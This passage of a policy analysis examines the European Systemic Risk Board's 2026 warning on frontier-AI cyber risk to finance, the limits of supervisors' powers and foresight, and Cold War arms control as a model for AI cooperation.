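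The ESRB can issue a warning, which identifies a significant systemic risk, or a recommendation, which also asks for specific action and sets a timetable. Article 16 allows it to address either one to the EU, member states, the ESAs, national authorities, the ECB as a banking supervisor, or the authorities that deal with failing banks, but not to banks or AI companies. The ESRB can also recommend changes in EU law to the Commission.

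The duty to act or explain applies only to recommendations. Under Article 17, an authority that receives one must report its actions to the European Parliament, the Council (where national ministers meet), the Commission and the ESRB, and justify any inaction. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Parliament, the Council and the ESAs concerned. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament can then invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding.

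No such duty exists for warnings. Article 3 makes the ESRB responsible for monitoring how authorities respond to its warnings, but those authorities do not have to tell it anything.

The board can adopt a warning by a simple majority of the members present, but a recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Publishing either also requires two-thirds, and under Article 18 the board must first give the Council time to react. If all 37 members voted, 19 could issue a confidential warning, but publishing it or adopting a recommendation would take 25.

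The ESRB cannot fine anyone, license an AI model, inspect a bank or set a bank's capital requirements. Nothing it issues binds a bank or an AI company. Even a public authority can decline to follow a recommendation if it gives good reasons.

In a crisis, the ESRB can start a stronger process by sending the Council a confidential warning. If the Council then declares an emergency, the ESAs can order national supervisors to act and, in some cases, give orders directly to firms. The ESRB itself makes none of the binding decisions.

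### The warning of June 2026

The General Board rated systemic cyber risk as "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, according to the ESRB press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). On 25 June the Board adopted Warning ESRB/2026/3 because it feared that attackers with frontier models could find and exploit flaws faster than firms could repair them. It published the warning on 7 July.

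The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) lists no addressees. The ESRB called it a warning "of a general nature" and made different requests of different groups.

| Who should act | What the ESRB asked for |
|---|---|
| Public and private operators | Review and update their cybersecurity |
| Supervisors and overseers | Make sure that important payment, settlement and market systems have adequate protection |
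| Financial authorities | Make sure that firms' boards are committed, responsibilities are clear, and firms have planned and funded their responses |
| All ESRB members | Consider what frontier models mean for their policies |
| Nobody in particular | Secure adequate access to new frontier models for the EU and its member states |

None of these requests has a deadline, and it would be hard to prove that an authority had ignored one. A supervisor could, for example, claim to have considered frontier models after a single meeting. The request for access to models concerns the geopolitical risk that Lagarde stressed in October, but it is the vaguest about who should act. The ESRB was clearer about the kind of access it wanted, arguing that the EU's single market in finance would fragment if only certain institutions or countries could use the models.

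The ESRB also committed its General Board to reassessing the risk every quarter and considering other action when needed, which leaves room for a recommendation later. Press reports of Lagarde's October speech mention no new instrument.

The board is more likely to have chosen a warning for speed than for lack of votes. Publishing the warning required the same two-thirds majority as a recommendation, although members who agree about a danger may still disagree about the remedy. To make a recommendation, the ESRB would have had to decide what each authority should do, and by when, about a threat it had considered less serious three months earlier. It also admitted that no fully effective framework for reducing the risk yet existed.

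### From the warning to individual banks

The ECB does have power over banks. On the day the ESRB published its warning, the ECB published a letter to the chief executives of the significant banks. The ECB asked them to assess the new threats without delay and to submit an action plan by 31 October 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow reported. Each plan had to include concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines, and cover immediate priorities and longer-term strategy.

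The letter also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. Pape noted in *ECB tells banks* (2026) that the letter previews what American regulators may eventually demand. International banks often use the same systems in several countries, so a European supervisor may improve security elsewhere without a global agreement.

Each bank's plan goes to its joint supervisory team, made up of ECB and national staff. The team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors progress. The ECB will also compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

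The comparison could reveal risks that no single plan would show. Suppose 60 banks plan to call the same security company in an emergency, and the company can send experts to only five clients at a time. If attackers hit all 60 banks in the same week, 55 will have to wait. A supervisor who reads the plans side by side can notice this and ask some banks to make other arrangements.

The ECB has not yet published results. Its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a 9 November meeting with euro area finance ministers, reported only that the ECB was assessing the plans and would share good practices. The widespread deficiencies that Walker reported show that the plans have a lot to fix, but they don't show whether the plans are any good.

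The ECB moved the deadline for its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to give banks more time. That is reasonable, since the same specialists probably work on both. But the ECB will wait five months longer for comparable data on all banks, at a time when the ESRB considers the risk severe.

The letter went only to significant banks. These hold most of the euro area's banking assets, but the ESRB was also worried about weaker firms. Smaller banks, which national authorities supervise directly, did not receive the letter. Neither did insurers, investment funds, banks in most EU countries outside the euro, or the operators of payment and settlement systems, whose protection the ESRB called essential.

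### What supervisors can enforce

The ECB's letter sets out expectations, and a disappointing plan does not by itself break the law. If the plan shows that a bank is failing to meet its duties under DORA, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors can order the bank to correct the problem. The ECB can also fine a significant bank up to 10% of its yearly turnover for breaching directly applicable EU law.

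DORA covers banks, insurers, investment firms, exchanges and many other financial firms. It makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for IT risk. Firms have to report major incidents, normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. Their contracts with technology suppliers must give them rights to information, and firms need an exit plan for services that support important functions.

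Firms also have to test their defences. Authorities select some of the more important firms for a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. That interval now looks long, because at the doubling rate AISI estimated, the security tasks that AI can complete would become about 200 times longer between tests. Supervisors can require more frequent tests without a change in the law, but each test takes months to prepare and there are few qualified testers.

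DORA also lets the ESAs designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Many banks use AI models through cloud services like these, so the ESAs can more easily examine the service that delivers a model than the company that trained it.

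A critical supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. Recommendations about its security are not binding, but the supplier must follow them or explain why it won't. As a last resort, supervisors can require financial firms to stop using the service. They would hesitate to do this to a supplier that hundreds of banks rely on, because the order could cause the disruption they want to prevent.

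The ESAs supported the ESRB's warning on the day it was published. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026), reports that the ESAs regard DORA and the AI Act as a strong foundation. They were also asking critical suppliers how they were adapting to the new threats.

The ESRB pointed to two laws that apply to technology makers. The AI Act imposes stricter rules on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in this law means wide-ranging harm from a model's capabilities, whether or not it involves finance. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of hardware and software to deal with flaws throughout a product's life, but it will not apply in full until December 2027. Until then, banks that depend on suppliers for repairs have less legal help when those suppliers are slow.

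### What a recommendation achieved

The ESRB has used its stronger instrument, the recommendation, on cyber risk before. In Recommendation ESRB/2021/17, adopted in December 2021, it asked the ESAs to work with the ECB, the ESRB itself and national authorities to prepare a coordinated EU response to major cross-border cyber incidents. Without such preparation, a bank in one country and an insurer in another might report similar failures to different authorities, and nobody would realise that the same attacker had caused both.

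The recommendation led to the pan-European Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework (EU-SCICF), which the ESAs announced in July 2024. Financial authorities use it to exchange information and coordinate their response to an incident. The framework cannot repair a payment system, but it can stop authorities from working against each other, as they would if one told banks to disconnect from a supplier that another was relying on to restore payments.

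The ESRB's recommendation asked named bodies for a specific result and required them to report on their progress. The 2026 warning does neither. The recommendation may only partly explain the result, though. The chairs of the ESAs are voting members of the General Board, so the ESRB was addressing bodies that had taken part in its discussions. EU lawmakers were also negotiating DORA at the time, which gave the authorities another reason to cooperate.

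Even with these advantages, more than two and a half years passed between the recommendation and the framework. If the ESRB had issued a recommendation on frontier AI in June 2026 and authorities took as long to carry it out, they would finish in early 2029. They could carry out a simpler recommendation, such as one to request action plans from more firms, much faster.

### Which parts of the speech fall within the mandate?

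Lagarde asked policymakers to anticipate risks to the whole financial system, which is the ESRB's job. Her concern about similar AI models in trading is within the board's remit, because the board covers markets and funds as well as banks. Her call for better cyber defences is also within that remit.

Access to foreign models is harder for the ESRB to address. The ESRB can treat a sudden loss of access as a systemic risk if many firms depend on the same models, and it can recommend backups, a wider choice of suppliers or new legislation. In its July press release, the ESRB also called on the EU to increase its "capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy". It cannot do this itself, because governments and the Commission decide whether to finance data centres or support European AI companies.

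Lagarde's own argument also implies that access to the models will fall outside the ESRB's remit. She expects it to become a question of national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. If she is right, defence and interior ministries will want to decide who gets access, and banks will be only one group of applicants.

American export controls are outside the ESRB's mandate, which lets it coordinate with foreign bodies only on macroprudential matters. Its natural contact in Washington is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury, but the Commerce Department issued the June order. The ESRB could still explain to American regulators how a cut-off might affect their own banks' European units, and hope that they would tell the Commerce Department.

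The ESRB has even less power to make an agreement on frontier AI modelled on arms control. The preamble to the European Union's 2010 regulation states that the ESRB should have no legal personality, so it cannot sign a treaty. The Commission usually negotiates treaties for the EU and the Council concludes them. The preamble does envisage an international role for the ESRB, but that role is meant to make the EU's voice heard on financial stability.

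Lagarde was still entitled to argue for such an agreement, because the chair represents the ESRB externally and a speech is not binding. She can also describe the financial damage that governments might overlook when they negotiate about weapons or trade.

The ESRB can cooperate internationally on a smaller scale under its existing rules. It can involve authorities from other countries in its work and let them observe board discussions relevant to the EU, as long as these do not concern individual firms or member states. British and American authorities could use such meetings to compare which AI suppliers their banks depend on. The comparison would help each of them and would not require a treaty.

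### Does the ESRB lack force?

The 2026 warning makes the ESRB easy to criticise. The board raised its rating to "severe" and described a profound change in the threat, but it required no one to act. It called on AI companies, software makers, security firms and the maintainers of open source software to respond, but it has no authority over any of them. A bank that ignores the warning breaks no rule, and its supervisor doesn't have to explain why it allowed this.

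Defenders of the ESRB usually argue that its General Board members have the powers it lacks. A governor who votes for a warning can act on it at home, at least where the national central bank also supervises banks. The ESRB's founders had this in mind. The preamble to the EU regulation that created the ESRB cites the expert report behind the reform, according to which macroprudential oversight is meaningless unless it can influence the supervision of individual firms.

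The ECB had planned its letter to banks before the ESRB adopted its warning, so the letter does not prove the ESRB's influence. Lagarde announced in mid-June that bank chief executives would receive a letter, The Next Web reported, and the ESRB's text mentions the request to banks among authorities' "current initiatives". The two institutions share a president and many concerns, so they may have reached the same conclusion together, and the ECB would probably have written to its banks without the ESRB.

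The warning could make more difference to authorities that had done less. The ESRB's reach across sectors is valuable here because a flaw in a common program may expose a Swedish bank, a French insurer and a fund manager in Luxembourg, none of which the ECB supervises. Regulation Tomorrow reported that the ESAs responded by working with national authorities to clarify what they expect of firms. If insurers and small banks receive demands similar to the ECB's, the ESRB can more credibly claim that its warning made a difference.

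Publicity also gives the ESRB some influence. The lawmakers who created it noted that publishing a recommendation can encourage authorities to comply, and publishing a warning should have a similar but weaker effect. A head of security can show a published warning to a board that is reluctant to spend money, and a member of parliament can ask a supervisor what it did in response. After a serious attack, an authority that had ignored a public warning would be under pressure to explain why, even without a legal duty to do so.

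But publishing a detailed account of which payment systems were weak would help attackers and frighten customers, so the ESRB has to leave out much of the information that would put pressure on a particular authority. It can send the details confidentially, but then the public cannot check whether anyone acted on them. Warnings may also lose their effect if the ESRB issues many and the predicted problems do not occur.

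Giving the ESRB binding powers would not clearly solve these problems. The ESRB has no inspectors, and it would duplicate the work of supervisors who know the firms better. Governments might also be less willing to let it comment on trade, technology and security if its opinions had legal force.

The ESRB could do more with the powers it already has. It could recommend that national authorities obtain action plans from smaller banks, insurers and payment systems by a fixed date, and that they compare the suppliers named in those plans. Authorities that refused would have to give their reasons to the European Parliament.

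## Can supervisors foresee AI risks in time?

Supervisors can foresee many of the ways AI might damage the financial system, but they have little basis for saying when this will happen or how likely it is. Lagarde's call to anticipate AI risks is reasonable if it means preparing for kinds of damage, such as a long payment outage, but too demanding if it means predicting which model will cause the damage and in which year.

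### Risk and uncertainty

Lagarde had explained the difficulty seven months before the speech in *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty* (2026), a lecture she gave in Bologna on 5 March. She drew on the American economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Knight called a danger a risk if people can estimate its probability, usually from past cases, and an uncertainty if they have no sound basis for an estimate.

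Her example of risk was the trade of medieval Italian merchants. Voyages were dangerous, but the same dangers recurred, so merchants who kept records could put a price on them. If a merchant knew that 50 ships had been lost on 1,000 similar voyages, he could estimate the chance of a loss at about 5%. A modern statistician would place it between 3.6% and 6.4%, which is precise enough to sell insurance.

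The same method fails for an AI-driven attack that spreads through the financial system, because no such attack has happened. Even if the yearly chance had stayed the same, three years without one would be compatible with any chance up to 63%. Twenty years without one would lower that limit to 14%. But the chance has surely changed, since attackers in 2024 did not have the models of 2026. More data from earlier years would not help much, because the threat was different then.

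Lagarde said people face uncertainty when the system that produced yesterday's data may not produce tomorrow's outcomes. Knight's idea of uncertainty was broader, since it also covered unique decisions in a stable world, but her version suits AI well. The ECB's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, similarly argued that bank supervisors could not simply watch standard indicators or "extrapolate trends from the past".

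Some AI risks are still measurable. Criminals attempt payment fraud every day, so a bank can estimate its losses and notice within weeks if AI is making them worse. Uncertainty is greatest for rare events that hit many firms at once, which are the events the ESRB exists to prevent.

### Signals and noise

Lagarde had sounded more confident in September 2025, when she opened the ESRB's ninth conference with *Cutting through the noise* (2025). She compared the ESRB's task to listening to a submarine's sonar, where a trained listener can still pick out the echo of a real danger as background noise grows. She argued that the structures of finance change, but its basic functions and the risks they create stay the same.

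In Bologna, by contrast, she said that models built on the recent past were no longer a sufficient guide. The speeches conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what kinds of damage can occur and the other is about how likely they are. A run on an investment fund works in much the same way whether a rumour or an AI agent starts it, so supervisors can know how a run would unfold without knowing how likely it is.

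Her main example in 2025 was stablecoins, crypto-assets whose issuers promise a stable value. In some schemes, a company in the EU and a company outside it jointly issue interchangeable coins. In a panic, holders everywhere would prefer to redeem their coins in the EU, where the law guarantees full value and forbids redemption fees. If the EU company had reserves for €2 billion of coins and holders tried to redeem €4 billion, it would run short. Lagarde could identify this weakness before any crisis because she could work it out from the rules and the holders' incentives.

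AI models are harder to assess this way. Nobody can work out from a contract how a model will behave in a crisis, and even its developer has to learn much of this by testing. Supervisors would also get many false alarms. If 200 new models and uses of AI appeared in a year and four of them could endanger the system, a review that caught all four but also flagged a tenth of the harmless ones would raise about 24 alarms, of which about 20 would be false.

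### When the technology changes within months

A forecast is useful only if it arrives early enough for people to act on it. Suppose supervisors need three months to assess a new AI ability, six to agree on a response and a year to get banks to carry it out, or 21 months in total. Cheap Chinese models took about four months to match Claude Mythos on simpler security tests, so to be ready by then, supervisors would have had to start about 17 months before Mythos existed.

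Supervisors could respond faster. In early December, Clancy reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers to AI cyber threats. A rough instruction that reaches banks in two weeks may prevent more harm than a careful one that takes a year, although supervisors would have to correct it more often.

Supervisors could also prepare measures that help no matter when the danger comes. In her 2024 address to the ESRB, Lagarde gave the example of quantum computers, which may one day break the encryption that protects online banking, though nobody knows when. The American standards institute NIST had finalised replacement encryption methods that August, and she wanted the whole economy to begin adopting them early. AI-driven attacks are harder to prepare for because they have already begun and no single replacement would stop them.

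Supervisors can also tie action to events instead of dates. A supervisor and a bank might agree now that once a freely downloadable model can complete a particular simulated attack, the bank will install urgent patches within two days and postpone less important work. Neither has to predict when that will happen, but they have to keep the test relevant, because a model might become dangerous in a way the test does not measure.

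### Counting users and suppliers

The simplest way to monitor AI use is to count the firms that use it. According to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026), more than 90% of the euro area banks under ECB supervision use AI. This count was useful while adoption was spreading, but it is now close to its maximum and does not distinguish light users from heavy ones. A better indicator would be how long each important service could continue without its AI supplier.

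Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding the results:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The result is 1 if one supplier has the whole market and close to 0 if there are many small ones. If five cloud companies each supply a fifth of the banks, *H* is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, which looks fairly diverse. But if four of them resell the same AI model, that model has 80% of the market and *H* rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The contracts are the same in both cases, so an authority that knows only who signed them will calculate 0.2.

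Incident records have a similar weakness. EconoTimes reported that outside suppliers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro area banks. Their share of the systemic risk may differ, because one incident at a supplier can hit dozens of banks.

Supervisors also measure some dangers much better than others. Euro area banks have lent about €62 billion directly to AI-related companies, or 1.2% of their corporate exposures. Banks record the value of each loan, so supervisors can measure this lending exactly. EconoTimes called this lending a smaller threat than weaknesses in systems and suppliers, which is plausible, but nobody has a figure in euros for the threat from those weaknesses.

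### Imagining what has not happened

Scenarios let supervisors study an event without first deciding how likely it is. In Bologna, Lagarde cited the forecasts the ECB published in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The main forecast was for inflation of about 5% that year. An accompanying scenario showed more than 7%, and actual inflation was over 8%.

She presented this as a success, and the scenario did prepare readers for much higher inflation than the main forecast showed. But the ECB had published two alternatives, only the harsher one exceeded 7%, and the outcome was worse than both. Economists also had decades of evidence on how energy prices feed into other prices, but they have nothing comparable on how losing an AI supplier would affect payments.

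Lagarde also suggested looking further back in history for periods that resemble the present, and chose the 1920s, when electricity and assembly lines transformed industry while the international order was breaking up. American manufacturing output per worker nearly doubled between 1919 and 1929, but trade fell from about 21% of world output in 1913 to 14% in 1929. She argued that policymakers treated technology and trade as separate subjects and missed how they affected each other. The comparison supports her later argument that AI risks interact, but it is only one case, and a historian who chose the 1990s might draw a more optimistic conclusion.

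In 2026 the ECB tried a reverse stress test, which relies less on its own imagination than an ordinary stress test does. The ECB set the size of the loss, and each bank had to work out what could cause it. In an ordinary test, every bank gets the same bad scenario and the supervisor measures the losses. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026), 110 banks had to devise severe but plausible geopolitical scenarios that would reduce their main capital ratio by three percentage points. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is a loss of about €3 billion.

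The Luxembourg bankers' association reported in *ECB reverse stress test puts geopolitical risk into focus* (2026) that the banks could generally build meaningful scenarios, but that their methods needed refining. The exercise concerned geopolitical shocks, but supervisors could adapt it to AI by asking each bank what would have to happen for its customers to lose access to payments for three days. One bank's answer might seem far-fetched, but if 70 banks independently named the same supplier, supervisors would have found a shared dependency that no single bank could have identified alone.

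### The test of 109 banks

According to The Next Web, Lagarde said in June 2026 that the ECB had tested 109 banks against a severe cyberattack scenario and that most of the weaknesses it found had since been fixed. The number matches the ECB's cyber resilience stress test, which ran from January to July 2024. The 2024 scenario did not involve AI, although The Next Web called the attack AI-powered. The ECB told banks to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and that an attack had severely damaged their core systems' databases, then examined how they would respond and recover.

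All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and supplied documents. Supervisors also visited 28 of them, which had to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems. The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery arrangements but needed to improve them. It wanted banks to plan for a wider range of attacks, meet their own recovery targets, and properly assess their dependence on important technology suppliers. The findings went into the ECB's annual review of each bank, but no bank formally passed or failed.

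The test has stayed useful partly because it started from a successful attack. A bank that can rebuild its databases from a clean copy can do so whether a person or an AI model broke in. A test of whether attackers could get in would have become outdated much faster.

But newer models could also make recovery harder. If a bank needs two days to recover from each successful attack, its customers lose two days of service a year with one attack a year, and 24 days with one a month. Attackers who stay hidden for longer can damage the backups. If a bank handles a million payments a day and its last clean backup is 30 days old, it has to reconstruct 30 million payments.

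The 2024 test also examined each bank's recovery separately, so it could not show whether 109 banks could recover in the same week while competing for the same specialists. About three-quarters of the banks (81) did not have to prove in practice that their plans worked. The deficiencies that Walker reported at 92% of banks suggest that fixing the weaknesses from one test leaves many others. They do not contradict Lagarde's statement, because the annual review covers much more than recovery.

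### Several shocks at once

On 4 December 2026, the Greek news site iefimerida reported that the ESRB had issued a danger signal for Europe's financial stability. The site described the danger as a triple shock linked to cyberattacks and AI, and indicated that new stress tests were coming.

The ESRB was already concerned about combined shocks in June. Its board judged then that the financial system had withstood severe disruption from war in the Middle East, but that several shocks at once could pose a significant risk (ESRB, *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting*, 2026).

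Such shocks can do more harm together than separately. A fund that suffers losses in a falling market may have to send cash to its trading partners the same day, which it can normally raise by selling bonds. If a cyberattack has stopped payments, the fund may be unable to deliver the cash even though it has enough assets, and its partners may treat it as bankrupt. Supervisors would miss this danger if they tested each shock separately, because the market fall alone would cause a loss the fund could bear and the attack alone would cause only an inconvenient delay.

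The ESRB is well placed to combine them, since it provides the adverse scenarios for EU-wide stress tests. In December 2025, Lagarde told the European Parliament that one of the ESRB's priorities was a top-down, system-wide stress test (Lagarde, 2025, *Hearing at the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*). In such a test, the authority models banks, funds and insurers together instead of adding up results each firm has calculated for itself.

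In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, funds, insurers and other firms how they would react to a market shock, then told them how the others had responded and asked again. Some funds had counted on borrowing from banks that did not intend to lend to them. A similar exercise for AI could show how banks' emergency plans would interact, which a comparison on paper may miss.

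### Data the ESRB has to ask for

A system-wide test needs detailed data, and the ESRB depends mostly on other authorities for that data. Article 15 of its founding regulation requires the ESAs, central banks, national supervisors and statistical offices to provide the information it needs. Under the 2010 text, the ESRB must first use existing statistics. It can then ask the ESAs for more information, normally in summary form that does not identify individual firms. If the ESAs cannot supply it in time, the ESRB can ask central banks and national authorities, and then the member state.

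The ESRB can request data on a single firm, but it must explain why the data are relevant to the whole system and consult the ESA concerned. Article 15 gives it no right to demand information directly from a bank or an AI company.

Summary figures can leave out information the ESRB needs. In a group of ten banks, for example, five might be unable to work without supplier A and five unable to work without supplier B. A failure of both suppliers would stop five banks if the same five depend on both, but all ten if different banks depend on each. The totals are the same in both cases, so the ESRB would need data on individual banks to tell them apart.

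In August 2024 Lagarde wrote to Aurore Lalucq, who chaired the European Parliament's economic committee, about data sharing between the ESRB and the ESAs. At the ESRB's conference the next month, she again asked lawmakers to help remove the barriers to safe sharing. Lagarde also wanted authorities to use AI to analyse supervisory data and find weaknesses faster, but AI would be of little use for this if they could not obtain the data.

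Some barriers exist for good reason. A list of every bank's most important suppliers would be valuable to attackers, and each extra copy would give them another place to steal it from. The ESAs could replace banks' names with codes, which would let the ESRB study the overlaps without knowing which bank was which. This would protect small banks better than large ones, because a country's largest bank is easy to recognise by its size.

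By December 2025, Lagarde was also defending the data that authorities already collected. As the EU tried to simplify its financial rules, she told the Parliament that the EU could use better technology and common standards to make reporting easier, as long as the data remained complete. Even full access would not solve everything, because the DORA registers have gaps and authorities collect them only once a year.

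### The warning of 2022

On 22 September 2022 the ESRB adopted its first general warning about the EU's financial system, which offers one earlier test of its foresight. The ESRB feared that the consequences of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, an energy shortage in the coming winter and the sharp rise in interest rates would create several severe risks at once, each making the others worse.

The following autumn, Lagarde told the ESRB's conference that this had "so far not come to pass", according to the news site PostTrade 360, which misdates the warning to 2023. The winter had been mild, and Europe had filled its gas stores and found other suppliers. EU banks had also withstood the rise in interest rates.

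Parts of the danger appeared elsewhere. The day after the ESRB adopted its warning, the British government announced large tax cuts and the price of its bonds plunged. This forced pension funds that had used borrowed money into a fire sale, which lasted until the Bank of England intervened. Many of the investment vehicles they used were based in Ireland and Luxembourg. In March 2023, losses on bonds helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in the United States, and UBS took over Credit Suisse in an emergency deal. The ESRB was right that higher interest rates could expose hidden weaknesses, but the combined EU crisis it had warned about did not happen.

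The calm does not show that the ESRB was wrong. Suppose an observer in 2022 thought the warning was equally likely to be sound or unfounded, and put the chance of a crisis each year at 20% if it was sound and 2% if it was not. After one calm year, the observer should still see a 45% chance that the warning was sound. It would take about 15 calm years for that chance to fall to 5%.

The calm also doesn't show that the warning worked. PostTrade 360 reported that the ESRB believed it had raised awareness, helped policymakers push through reforms and discouraged firms from making hasty decisions. This is possible, but the mild winter would have helped Europe even without a warning. If a sound warning had halved the danger, the observer's estimate after a calm year would be 48%, so a successful warning is even harder to tell from an unfounded one.

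Lagarde told the Parliament in 2025 that financial stability "is about what could happen, not what is likely to happen". She was right about the ESRB's job, but by that standard no outcome could prove a warning wrong. The ESRB's general ratings have the same problem. In November 2025, *Outcomes of the 60th General Board meeting* (2025) called systemic risks elevated, and in March 2026, *Outcomes of the 61st General Board meeting* (2026) called them still elevated and rising. The system held up throughout, but that doesn't prove either rating wrong. Outsiders can learn more from the June rating, because the board raised cyber risk to severe while judging that other risks had eased.

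The steps by which a danger should develop are easier to check. In July 2026 the ESRB expected other companies to match the most capable security models soon and attackers to benefit first. Within five months, other models had matched or passed Mythos on several tests, and the British authorities had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. So the ESRB was right about the direction of the threat, although nothing has yet tested its fear of a systemic crisis.

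### Acting too early or too late

Acting early has drawbacks. EconoTimes reported in December that HSBC's technology teams were setting aside optional system changes because of warnings about AI and new threats to encryption. This frees staff for security work, but a long freeze would also delay useful improvements, perhaps including the replacement of old and vulnerable systems. Slower adoption of AI and repeated false alarms are also drawbacks.

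Acting late can cost far more, because nobody can build a backup or train staff during an outage. The invented figures below show why supervisors may not need to know the probability of a crisis.

| Choice | Cost if no crisis comes | Cost if a crisis comes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | €0 | €100 billion |
| Prepare backups and practise using them | €2 billion | €40 billion |
| Keep AI out of all important work | €15 billion | €30 billion |

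On average, preparation costs least if the chance of a crisis is between about 3% and 57%. A supervisor who thinks the chance is 5% and one who thinks it is 50% can therefore agree to prepare. A ban on AI in important work is worth its cost only if a crisis is more likely than not.

Backups might reduce the damage by much less than the table assumes, and each month of delay might make them more expensive. A precaution can also stop being useful as models change, so supervisors should decide in advance when to review it. The ECB already takes this approach to bank capital. It wants banks to keep their capital buffers while authorities remain free to adjust them, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026).

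An authority can lower a capital requirement within weeks. Decisions to close a manual payments team or end a contract with a second supplier are harder to reverse, because the staff find other jobs and the supplier may leave the market. Supervisors who cannot tell how likely a crisis is should therefore question those decisions first.

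## Is Cold War arms control a good model for cooperation on AI?

Cold War arms control shows that rivals can agree on limits while they compete, which is the main point Lagarde used it to make. It is a weaker guide to designing an AI agreement, because inspectors could count missiles and weigh uranium, but nobody yet has an equally good way to check what a rival's models can do. Governments could more easily extend the cooperation that financial regulators built after 2008, although it gives them little power over the companies that develop the models.

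### Why European law is not enough

Lagarde's case for global cooperation starts from the limits of the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses what it calls systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must test the model, reduce the dangers it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

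These powers do little against an attacker abroad. A criminal who attacks a bank in Frankfurt can use a model that its developer never offered in Europe. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not restrain a hostile state like the one in the ESRB's most severe scenario. Lagarde's claim that frontier models require global cooperation therefore holds even if the Act works as intended.

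Lagarde's precedent, according to Anadolu Ajansı, was that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own nuclear forces and worked to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Only the limits on their own forces required the two powers to give something up.

Lagarde's appeal to shared interests supports non-proliferation better than it supports limits on the two powers' own models. China and the United States would both suffer if criminals could stop payments, so both have a reason to keep dangerous models away from criminals. But each may still want the most capable model for its own intelligence services. Lagarde called it short-sighted for the United States to see an agreement only as a brake on its lead. Her argument is good for criminal attacks, because being ahead does not protect American banks from someone using a slightly older model. But American officials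 may value the lead itself as an advantage over China.

### How her proposal grew during 2026

Lagarde had asked for less in March, when she proposed several layers of cooperation in her Bologna lecture, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*. Countries would reform global institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and allies would work closely together on supply chains. She wanted only "minimum viable" cooperation with rivals, in areas that included AI safety.

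Lagarde first made the Cold War comparison in a speech in Venice on 17 June, five days after the American export-control order. The symposium was about work in the age of AI, but she argued that financial crises had destroyed more jobs and savings than technology ever had. The Next Web reported that she wanted global governance of AI modelled on the non-proliferation agreements. She said that Europe could not stop AI, even with sound regulation, but could prepare for it.

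Her other theme in Venice was Europe's dependence on a handful of companies in one country. According to a machine-translated report in Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU*, she said that access to the most advanced models stopped for 90 minutes. She probably meant that Anthropic received 90 minutes' notice, since the models were still offline when she spoke.

By October, Lagarde was also citing the limits that the superpowers placed on their own forces, and appealing to the United States. The change makes sense after the events of the spring and summer, but it made her proposal much harder to carry out. "Minimum viable" cooperation might mean a phone line that officials in both countries answer, while limits on the leading models would require each government to trust, or check, that the other was complying.

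Non-proliferation can also restrict Europe's own access to models. The June order was an attempt at non-proliferation, and it cut off European banks too. Lagarde wants tighter control of dangerous models and secure European access to them, so an agreement would have to provide both.

### Hawking's race

The line Lagarde borrowed from Hawking comes from the Zeitgeist conference in London in 2015. According to *Stephen Hawking on A.I*, a collection of his remarks, he predicted that computers would overtake humans within 100 years and said people would have to make sure the computers' goals matched their own. He then described the future as "a race between the growing power of technology" and the wisdom to use it. The line appears again in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published after his death in 2018, with the added hope that wisdom would win.

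Others were using the same image at the time. *The wisdom race is heating up*, from the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of powerful technologies, presented 2015 headlines about AI, gene editing and nuclear weapons as signs of a single race.

Hawking was worried about machines that surpass people, which is a much larger subject than bank security. But his image suits Lagarde's argument because the race is between technology and wisdom, not between countries. If China and the United States both develop models faster than they learn to control them, both are losing that race, regardless of which country is ahead of the other. The quotation offers no evidence that an agreement would work. It also leaves open whether people should gain wisdom faster or slow the technology down, and governments disagree about that.

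### What the nuclear agreements did

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, divided countries into two groups. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, but promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other countries that joined promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology and gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb either.

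The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise. These countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so it has a definite quantity to look for.

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their own forces in separate agreements.

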